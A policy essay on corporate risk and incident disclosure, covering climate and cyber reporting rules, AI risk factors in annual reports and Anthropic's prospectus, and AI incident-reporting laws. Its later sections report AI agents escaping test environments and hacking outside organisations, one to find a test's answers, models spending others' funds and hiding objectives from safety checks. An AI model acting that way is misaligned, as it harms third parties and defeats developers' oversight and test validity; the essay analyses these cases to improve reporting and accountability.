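In later work, Bingler and colleagues measured cheap talk as the share of a company's climate commitments that are not specific. If a report contains 20 passages that make commitments and 12 of them name no concrete action, amount or date, the score is 12/20, or 0.6. They applied this measure to companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large and medium-sized companies in rich countries. According to *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), voluntary disclosure was often associated with more cheap talk, and cheap talk was associated with faster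 growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. Cheap talk was less common among companies that investors had pressed specifically on climate.

These are correlations, and a fast-growing company may have rising emissions and vague plans because it does not know how large it will be in five years. *Detecting Greenwashing* also reports that larger emitters tend to disclose more, perhaps because they have more to explain or want to protect their image. In either case, the amount a company writes about climate is a poor guide to how well it is dealing with it.

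Disclosure mandates seem to work better when they require companies to report a number. From 2013, Britain required companies with a main stock market listing to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared those companies' plants with plants elsewhere in Europe's carbon market. Emissions at the British companies' plants fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no detectable loss in gross margins. Each plant's emissions were already public through the carbon market, so the main change was that companies now had to report the total where shareholders would see it.

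*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Sorabh Tomar, 2023) found a reduction of almost the same size, 7.9 percent, after the US government began publishing emissions from individual plants. Its evidence suggests that managers compared their plants with their rivals' and saw that they could do better. Neither study is a randomised experiment, and companies can also lower reported emissions by moving high-emission work to plants outside the scheme. Still, two mandates in different countries seem to have changed what companies did, and no one has shown that for Item 1C.

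Climate risk disclosure has spread internationally, but it is often incomplete. The TCFD's last status report, in October 2023, found that 58 percent of the companies it reviewed made at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures, up from 18 percent two years earlier, but only 4 percent made all 11. The task force then disbanded. The International Sustainability Standards Board, which sets global reporting standards, has built the task force's recommendations into a standard that governments can make compulsory. By June 2025, 36 jurisdictions had adopted or used the board's standards or were completing plans to do so, though some have adopted only parts of the standards or allow companies several years to comply.

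### Why tonnes compare and readiness doesn't

A company can calculate its direct emissions from its fuel bills, because burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide whoever burns it. Other gases convert into the same unit, with a tonne of methane counting as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. An investor can therefore divide each company's total emissions by its revenue and rank the companies in an industry. The comparison is much less reliable for emissions from suppliers and customers, which companies mostly estimate.

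Cyber readiness has no unit comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide, and obvious substitutes such as breach counts are misleading. Suppose one company stops 99 percent of attacks and faces 1,000 a year, while another stops 95 percent and faces 10. The first suffers ten successful attacks a year and the second, on average, one every two years. Ranking them by breaches puts the company with weaker defences first. A company that searches harder for intruders will also find more of them. And unlike reporting emissions, publishing a list of late patches would increase the risk being reported, because attackers could use the list.

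Companies' emissions figures can be compared partly because they measure something narrower than climate risk. They do not show how many of a company's warehouses would flood, and disclosures about flood risk are nearly as hard to compare as the cybersecurity disclosures under Item 1C.

AI risk is hard to measure for some of the same reasons as cyber risk. A developer that tests its models more aggressively will record more escapes, and a company that reviews its chatbot's answers will find more errors than one that doesn't. The closest equivalent to a tonne of emissions is the amount of computation used in training, but a careful developer and a reckless one could report the same figure.

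### AI in annual reports

Companies have very quickly begun to include AI risk factors in their annual reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 US annual reports for AI-related words. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports of UK-listed companies. Niemann applied a stricter test, counting only the Fortune 100 companies that gave AI its own risk factor.

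| What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US companies that mention AI in their risk factors | 4% (financial year 2020) | 43% (financial year 2024) |
| UK annual reports that mention a risk from AI | 2.8% (published 2020) | 41.2% (published 2025) |
| Fortune 100 companies with a separate AI risk factor | 14% (2024) | 36% (2025) |

The US and UK figures are close, although the two countries have different disclosure laws and neither has a disclosure item specific to AI. Most of the increase came after the release of ChatGPT. In Britain the share rose from 9.8 percent in 2023 to 30.4 percent in 2024. Sudden, widespread alarm about a new technology explains this better than regulators' guidance does. Companies probably also imitated one another, since Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that companies' cyber sections resemble those of their competitors.

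About 26 percent of US companies mentioned AI among their risks but not when describing their business, while only 7 percent did the reverse. Some of the 26 percent face real dangers from other people's AI, such as fraud with faked voices. Others may have added a sentence because their lawyers saw a similar one in a competitor's report. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that many were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing. Legal and competitive risks came up most often.

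To measure how generic the British passages are, Jaworski and Sutton graded each one as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A substantive passage has to explain how the harm would happen and name a control, a system or a target. Their example of boilerplate is a warning that AI "may impact our business", and their example of a substantive passage is a £5 million plan to bring three systems into line with the EU's AI Act. In 2025, only 4.3 percent of all reports met the substantive standard, about a tenth of those that mentioned AI risk.

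The 4.3 percent figure probably somewhat understates the share of reports that contain anything useful. Each report got the grade that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed paragraph and four vague ones would not count. On 474 passages that a person had labelled, the classifier found 97 percent of the real risk mentions, but 18 percent of the passages it marked as risks were not. A single annotator made those labels and settled disagreements after seeing the classifier's answers, which may overstate its accuracy. Correcting for these problems is unlikely to raise a share from a tenth to a half.

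Companies rarely report harm that AI has already caused. Jaworski and Sutton found such disclosures in only seven of 9,821 reports. Some companies have surely had no serious incident, and others may have judged theirs too small to mention. Still, seven is very few when 643 reports from a single year in the collection warn of harm AI might cause. So few disclosures are also what one would expect if lawyers believe that warning of a risk protects a company, while admitting harm creates evidence against it.

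AI mentions may already be losing value as a signal, as cyber mentions did after 2011. Investors can learn much less about a company from an AI warning now that 43 percent of companies give one than they could when 4 percent did, and what they can still learn is in the details. If Jaworski and Sutton repeat their count for the whole of 2027, more than 60 percent of reports will probably mention AI risk, and fewer than 15 percent will probably be substantive by the same test. A higher substantive share without a new rule would be evidence that companies improve their disclosure on their own as they gain experience.

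### What the SEC's advisers asked for

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee passed its recommendation on AI disclosure on December 4, 2025, by 14 to two with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). According to Crowell's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies would define "artificial intelligence", disclose how the board oversees its use, if it does, and report the material effects of AI separately for their internal operations and for what they sell to consumers.

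According to a source the committee cited, 60 percent of S&P 500 companies see AI as a material risk, but only 40 percent provide AI-related disclosures and 15 percent disclose anything about board oversight. The committee called the result "uneven and inconsistent". It proposed adding the new material to existing parts of the annual report, including the cybersecurity item, and giving companies up to a year to prepare. The law blog freewritings.law described the proposal as similar in spirit to the SEC's cyber rules.

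That similarity is a reason for caution about the second part. A requirement to describe board oversight of AI would probably produce the same kind of text as Item 1C, and many boards have already named a board committee they could mention. The first part would help less than it appears to, because the committee suggested that companies might write their own definitions, so two banks could report on "AI" and mean different things.

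The third part is the most promising because some of what it covers can be measured. The committee's examples include job cuts due to AI, spending on AI investment-advice platforms, and how an airline uses AI to set prices. An investor can compare two companies' spending or staff reductions much as they compare emissions, although each company would have to decide how many of its job cuts AI had caused.

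Atkins rejected the idea the same day. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports his argument that existing rules already require companies to disclose anything material about AI. Crowell quotes him urging the Commission not to write detailed requirements for "every 'new thing' that affects a business". Commissioner Hester Peirce doubted the need to "force conformity" when industries use AI so differently.

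Atkins has a point about new risks, because a separate item for each one would make annual reports even longer. But the existing rules already applied to the British and American reports that researchers found so generic, so relying on those rules means accepting roughly the present quality. Without a new rule, the SEC could still write to individual companies and ask them to be more specific, but the evidence on such letters is not encouraging either. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found no clear difference in Item 1C between companies that had recently received an SEC letter about their reports and companies that had not.

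All three parts of the recommendation concern companies that use AI. Investors would learn very little from them about whether a developer can control its models, unless losing control had already become a material cost.

### The end of the world as a risk factor

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. A prospectus contains the same kind of risk factors as an annual report. Anthropic's risk factors are 69,800 words long, about 30 percent of the filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Reading them at 240 words a minute would take almost five hours. Facebook's parent company had 15,600 words of risk factors when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

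Anthropic's S-1 filing warns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) also quotes the filing's warnings that models could develop faster than the company's safety measures and could act harmfully without human involvement. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

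Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's risk disclosure is candid. Chakravorti credits the company with "unusual zeal" in telling investors what could go wrong for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly, and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because a frank sentence is easy to miss in a text of 69,800 words.

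Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) points to how hard it is for investors to judge such risks. For extinction itself, the difficulty is almost total. Let *p* be the probability that humanity dies out, and suppose an Anthropic share would otherwise be worth *a* and the same money in a supermarket chain *b*. Both are worth nothing if nobody is left to own them, so their expected values are (1 − *p*)*a* and (1 − *p*)*b*. The factor (1 − *p*) cancels when the two are compared, and Anthropic is the better purchase exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. An investor who believes the warning may want to campaign against the company or spend the money now, but the risk of extinction gives them no financial reason to prefer the supermarket.

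Smaller catastrophes are different, because they could ruin Anthropic but not the supermarket. If an incident that would cost shareholders $50 billion had a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and investors could discount Anthropic's share price accordingly. But they would need some basis for both numbers. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, but that is a personal estimate about the whole technology, and investors can't derive either number from it.

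The quality of the individual warnings varies a great deal. The table sets two phrases from Anthropic's filing side by side.

| | Boilerplate | More specific |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Rapid development "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" | "our models write a large and growing share of our code" |
| What a reader learns | A bad event could be bad for the company | A fault in today's models could spread into the company's systems and later models |
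| What a reader could ask next | Hardly anything | What share, who reviews the code, and what have the reviews found? |

Ortutay quotes the first phrase and Nolan the second. Even the second fails the test of replacing the company's name, because it would also be true of other leading AI developers, though the industry is very small. It would be substantive by Jaworski and Sutton's standard if Anthropic added the share of code and described the checks. Competitors would learn something from those details and attackers might too, so the security argument for saying less applies here as well.

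Investors can use the specific passages as a baseline and, once Anthropic files annual reports, check each year whether a warning has become a description of something that happened. The Facebook case gives Anthropic a legal reason to make that change. In the passage on models that hide their objectives, Anthropic already describes a present problem and warns that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". This is unusually useful for a risk factor, because it gives investors a reason to put less trust in Anthropic's future safety results.

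Investors can do little in response to the warnings except decline to buy shares, since the founders can outvote them on nearly everything. If enough investors declined, Anthropic would have to sell its shares for less.

Chakravorti objects that the filing counts harm to outsiders only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products could do to everyone else. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and, by his reading, never mentions the loss of skills among people who depend on it.

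The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to report both how climate change and other environmental and social problems affect them and how they affect people and the environment, a principle called double materiality. This covers effects on others that the US test of materiality can leave out, but compliance is expensive, and the EU has since exempted most of the companies it originally meant to cover.

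Anthropic already has a weak version of the duty. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's statements so far describe effort rather than results. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance profit and purpose, and the people who would suffer from an escaped model have no right to demand a better report.

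Anthropic's first annual report will probably repeat the existential warning nearly word for word, without giving a probability or a dollar amount. A figure for how often its models evaded controls during the year, or for how much of the code they wrote nobody reviewed, would be more useful to investors and the public than another long discussion of existential risk.

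## Incident reporting

Investors may read an annual report a year after the events it covers, but incident reports should arrive within days, while other companies can still protect themselves.

AT&T's 2024 breach shows the steps between discovering a breach and reporting it. On April 19, AT&T learned that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records. Its staff had to check the claim and take it to senior managers, who had to decide whether the theft was material. Under the SEC's rule, a company has four business days to report a breach after deciding that it is material. AT&T did not file until July 12 because the Justice Department had twice approved a delay for national security or public safety.

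After a company reports an attack, someone still has to work out why it succeeded and warn others who are exposed to it. AT&T's filing did neither, and it didn't name Snowflake, the cloud platform that held the records. The security firm Mandiant had explained in June that attackers were using stolen passwords to enter the accounts of Snowflake customers who had not turned on a second login check. About 165 organisations were potentially exposed.

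Some incidents drop out at each step before reaching the regulator. Suppose a group of companies suffers 1,000 incidents. Staff notice 600 and tell senior managers about 300, and 5 percent of those 300 meet the legal trigger for reporting. The regulator receives 15 reports. If staff noticed every incident and still passed on half, it would receive 25. If detection stayed the same but half of the escalated incidents met the trigger, it would receive 150. A narrow trigger can therefore keep the number of reports low even when companies detect every incident.

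Climate risk offers little precedent for incident reporting, because even a single event such as a flood is hard to attribute to climate change. The SEC's climate rule would have required companies to report certain costs of severe weather in their annual financial statements, with no requirement to report within days of an event.

### The four-day clock

The SEC's rule requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, so a company that reasonably spends six weeks investigating and then files within four business days of deciding the incident is material is on time.

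At first, companies filed faster than they had to. *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2024) summarises a review by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton of the first 11 companies to use Item 1.05. The companies filed an average of 5.45 business days after detecting the incident, and eight filed within four. Nine identified no material impact, although Item 1.05 is meant for material incidents. They probably feared being accused of filing late more than the embarrassment of filing unnecessarily.

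Early filings can also be wrong. In February 2024 the health insurer UnitedHealth reported an attack on Change Healthcare, its payments business. The company said it suspected hackers linked to a foreign state and had not determined that the attack was likely to materially affect its finances. The attackers turned out to be a criminal ransomware gang, the attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion that year, and the breach affected roughly 190 million people.

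On May 21, 2024, the SEC's staff discouraged companies from using Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) recounts that the staff pointed to the item's title, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents". Companies that wanted to disclose an immaterial incident, or one whose materiality they had not yet determined, could use Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for other events. Investors could then treat an Item 1.05 filing as a sign of a serious incident.

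Companies took the advice. By February 11, 2025, 26 companies had reported incidents under the mandatory Item 1.05, and 28 had used the voluntary Item 8.01 since the staff's statement, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), which draws on Debevoise's figures. By May 2026, Debevoise's tracker listed 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five in both groups, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki. If Debevoise counted the same way both times, only three more companies used Item 1.05 in those 15 months.

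Part of the explanation is that a large company can absorb most breaches. AT&T lost call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers, yet reported in its filing that the theft had not had a material impact on its operations. Companies may also be judging materiality in their own favour. ComplianceHub.Wiki notes that the SEC had not yet penalised anyone for a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, so such favourable judgements have carried little risk. The counts can't show which explanation matters more, because outsiders don't see the incidents that companies judged immaterial and did not disclose.

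The law firm Hunton found that the first six companies to file mostly described their incidents in general terms and followed the rule's wording. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that later filings gave more detail about the systems and data affected. Levi Strauss, for example, reported under Item 8.01 in August 2026 that an outsider had used deception to get into three employees' computers and had copied corporate information, according to *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*.

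Investors can judge from Levi's report roughly how bad the incident was, but a security chief at another clothing company would learn almost nothing from it about how to prevent a similar one. Some banking groups want the SEC to repeal the reporting rule. Even if the rule stays in place, it will not help defenders much, because it was written for shareholders.

### Reporting to the government in confidence

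Congress designed a different system for defenders in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of March 2022. The act followed the SolarWinds attack and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. It requires the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to collect reports from organisations such as power companies and hospitals. These organisations would have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

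The 72 hours start when the organisation reasonably believes such an incident has happened, regardless of how it might affect investors. The act exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and stops regulators from punishing a company solely on the basis of what it reported. In return, CISA should get the technical details that companies leave out of SEC filings, and can use them to warn others.

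More than four and a half years later, nobody has to file these reports. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would have covered about 316,000 organisations, and many of them objected that it was too broad. The act required a final rule by October 2025, but CISA missed that date. A shutdown at its parent department then disrupted its schedule further, and by July 2026 it was aiming for September. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, with the question of who must report still open, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still awaiting review there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA has added questions about attackers' techniques to its existing form.

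The SEC proposed its own cyber rule in the same month that Congress passed the act, and finished it the next year without an order from Congress. So even if Congress ordered an agency to collect AI incident reports, they might not arrive soon. CISA's job was harder than the SEC's, though, because it had to define an incident for water utilities, hospitals and software companies at once.

It also had to fit its rule around many others. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force in 2023. A bank, for instance, has 36 hours to tell its supervisor about a serious computer failure. Federal contractors that handle sensitive data will soon have another 72-hour reporting deadline (Starks,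 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*).

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has promised that CISA's rule will fit into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The act already lets a company skip the CISA report if it sends a similar one to another agency that has agreed to share it. Filling in five forms during an attack is a poor use of responders' time, but some overlap is legitimate because a bank supervisor needs to know whether payments will fail, while CISA wants to know how the attackers got in.

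### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2022 the US set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of federal officials and private security experts, to study the worst cyber incidents. It modeled the board on the agency that investigates plane crashes, but did not give it that agency's power to compel people to testify or hand over documents.

The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 break-in at Microsoft in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board made findings that few companies would volunteer in a filing. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and that the company's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, come to doubt it, and left it uncorrected for months. Microsoft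 corrected the explanation in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

The board completed only three reviews. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies, including AT&T. An executive order had created the board, so no act of Congress protected it. CISA may soon receive thousands of incident reports a year, but the public no longer has the one body that explained a few incidents thoroughly.

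### What AI developers must report

| Law | Reportable event | Deadline | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | No, starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes, but no fines until August 2026 |

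The two state laws and a similar one in Illinois use the same four-category definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the categories require actual harm. Two of these cover deaths and injuries, one after somebody steals or tampers with a model and the other after a developer loses control of one. The third covers harm from a catastrophe of the size SB 53 describes. The fourth category covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

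A developer that loses control of a model without injuring anyone may therefore have nothing to report. Under the 2022 cyber act, by contrast, a power company would have to report a serious intrusion even if it caused no outage.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to periodically send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, whether or not an incident has occurred. These summaries and the incident reports both go through a confidential system, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. To address overlap with federal rules, the law lets the office designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least as strict, which developers could then follow instead, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. No such federal requirement exists yet.

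The EU's list of serious incidents includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office.

Companies that use AI fall mostly under older rules. If a bank's AI agent brings down its payment system, the 36-hour rule applies, because that rule covers accidents as well as attacks. If a chatbot leaks customers' personal data, breach notification laws may apply. But no general US law requires a lender to report that its software has been turning down applicants unfairly. The EU would require makers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, though the Commission wants to postpone this and other duties.

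### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents; staff let the test continue |
| July 9 to 13 | Agents carry out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet |
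| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models did it |
| August 10 | A California official testifies that OpenAI did not have to report the incident under SB 53 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for the August hearing, gives the count of hacking actions.

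Hardly any of the reporting duties applied. Neither company was listed on a stock exchange, so Item 1.05 did not apply. CISA's rule was not in force, and it would mainly require reports from the organisation that suffers a break-in. New York's law had not taken effect.

SB 53 was in force, and it is arguable whether the incident fit the law's deception category. Arnold and Llerena think that the agents may have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. They think a materially higher risk of catastrophe would be the hardest element to show, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that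 Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office said at the hearing only that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The EU's rules are the most likely source of a binding duty to report, because the break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. If OpenAI had traced the attack to its models by July 21, a report was due by July 26. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument is stronger for the internal prototype involved than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are confidential.

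Hugging Face said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal agencies, but KQED cites a spokesperson who said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI (2026) also published a statement and updated it as its review continued. All of these disclosures appear to have been voluntary in the United States.

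The date of discovery is also disputed. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, while KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its tests. Both could be true if OpenAI saw the activity early without realising where it led.

If California had required developers to report whenever agents moved through their networks without permission, a 15-day deadline counted from the June 27 alert would have fallen on July 12, during the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, nine days before the recorded hacking began. State officials might have done nothing with the report, but OpenAI's managers would have had to read and approve it. One of them might then have stopped the test, although the staff on call had the same facts and saw no need to.

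Arnold and Llerena recommend that developers report events, including surprising behaviour and security failures, based on how much they would teach officials about the risks. They object that the current laws require developers to establish facts, such as deception, that an incident report should help to uncover. Their objection is persuasive, but judging what officials would find informative could be as hard as judging materiality. A developer can determine much more quickly whether a model entered a system without permission.

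OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants a stronger version. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company has asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and testing. Smaller competitors may find this monitoring expensive, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to ask for it. The request still makes sense because companies can only report incidents they have detected.

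### More incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered other organisations' systems. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that none of the organisations had noticed, while CyberScoop says that two of the three had not noticed. By late September, Anthropic had counted four incidents, according to Mascellino.

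Meta confirmed a similar case, in which an outside evaluator mistakenly gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not published a full report. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found cases in its own evaluations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

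OpenAI's public page for such incidents listed 19 by mid-October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most had happened in May or June but that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. On June 26, for example, a model spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet to complete a task, and OpenAI found out in September. A 15-day reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten a delay of more than two months before discovery.

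In ordinary cyber incidents, the victim usually files the report. That works badly when a developer's models cause the harm, because the victims may not know about it, as most did not in Anthropic's case. Only the developer has the records, so it is the natural party to report, and it should also have to warn the victims. SB 53 does not require developers to warn victims. OpenAI has nevertheless contacted more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

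The largest figure comes from Mills (2026), who reports in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies.

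A count of incidents means little without the number of test runs. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in one experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempts. Reports should therefore give the number of runs, as road safety statistics give deaths per mile driven, and separate behaviour provoked by the test from the rest.

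### Confidential or public

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the bill text reproduced by Sidley. Secrecy has advantages, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help attackers, and lawyers will approve a franker report if plaintiffs cannot read it. Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting programme. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. The programme has collected more than two million reports.

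Confidential channels have already worked for AI on a small scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Most of the incidents come from public documents, but companies shared two anonymously. METR cautions that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies concealed or missed.

The summer of 2026 also provided good evidence for making incident reports public. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and would have had no reason to if OpenAI had instead filed a confidential report with California officials. Those officials could have warned other companies, but only if they had understood the report quickly and had permission to share it. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict such sharing, and that existing laws require reports to include little more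 than a date and a short summary.

A weakness of voluntary publication is that candid companies attract the most trouble. OpenAI has published more about its incidents than most developers, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports the lawsuit that followed. A developer that has said nothing might reasonably conclude that silence is safer. Mandatory reporting would remove much of the advantage of staying silent, because every developer would have to disclose the same kinds of event.

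Published investigations can also omit the most important questions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel Microsoft either, but it did not accept such limits, and its most valuable findings were about Microsoft's management.

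The most useful arrangement would probably combine a quick confidential report to officials, a prompt warning to victims and a public account a few months later, once the developer has fixed the weakness. In the worst cases, an independent investigator should write the public account. None of the state laws requires this much. SB 53 provides for an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

That first summary will probably list fewer than five critical safety incidents for 2026, although OpenAI alone has published several times that many of its own. If it lists dozens, developers are interpreting the reporting trigger more broadly than state officials did in August.

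## Outside checks: audits, certificates and ratings

Annual reports and incident reports depend on a company describing itself honestly. An outside check reduces that dependence. It needs a standard, evidence from inside the company, an assessor who compares the evidence with the standard, a finding, and someone who acts on the finding. For shops that take payment cards, the standard is a list of security requirements written by the card industry. An assessor hired by the shop examines the systems that handle cards and reports whether they comply. The card companies can act on the finding by refusing to process payments for a shop that fails.

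An outside check can fail because the company picks and pays the assessor, because the scope leaves out the weak point, or because the finding describes one day and conditions change afterwards.

### Target's certificate

In September 2013, an assessor found that the American retailer Target complied with the card standard. At about the same time, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), hackers stole a login from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and project paperwork. They entered the network on November 12 and had put malicious software on most of Target's tills by the end of the month. They took 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on December 12. The breach had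 cost the company $248 million by the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

Target later told investors that the assessor had approved "the portion of our network that handles payment card information". The contractor's login apparently gave access to a billing system outside that portion. The card standard required a second login check for remote access to card systems, but a former manager said Target rarely required one of minor contractors. The boundary of the assessment did not stop the hackers from moving from the edge of the network to the tills.

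Target's certificate also dated from September, before the breach. Target's security software raised alerts when the hackers installed tools for moving the data out, but nobody acted on them. An inspection in September that confirms a company has alarms can't show whether staff will respond to one in late November. The committee's staff relied on press reports and outside experts, and how the hackers reached the tills remains unclear. The gap between the certificate and the breach is well established, however, because Target's finance chief testified to the September date.

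Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, described Target as one of a growing list of companies that had passed their annual card-security inspection and reported a breach within a year. Nearly all large retailers have to pass this inspection, so almost any that suffers a breach will have passed it, and the list therefore doesn't show that certification is useless.

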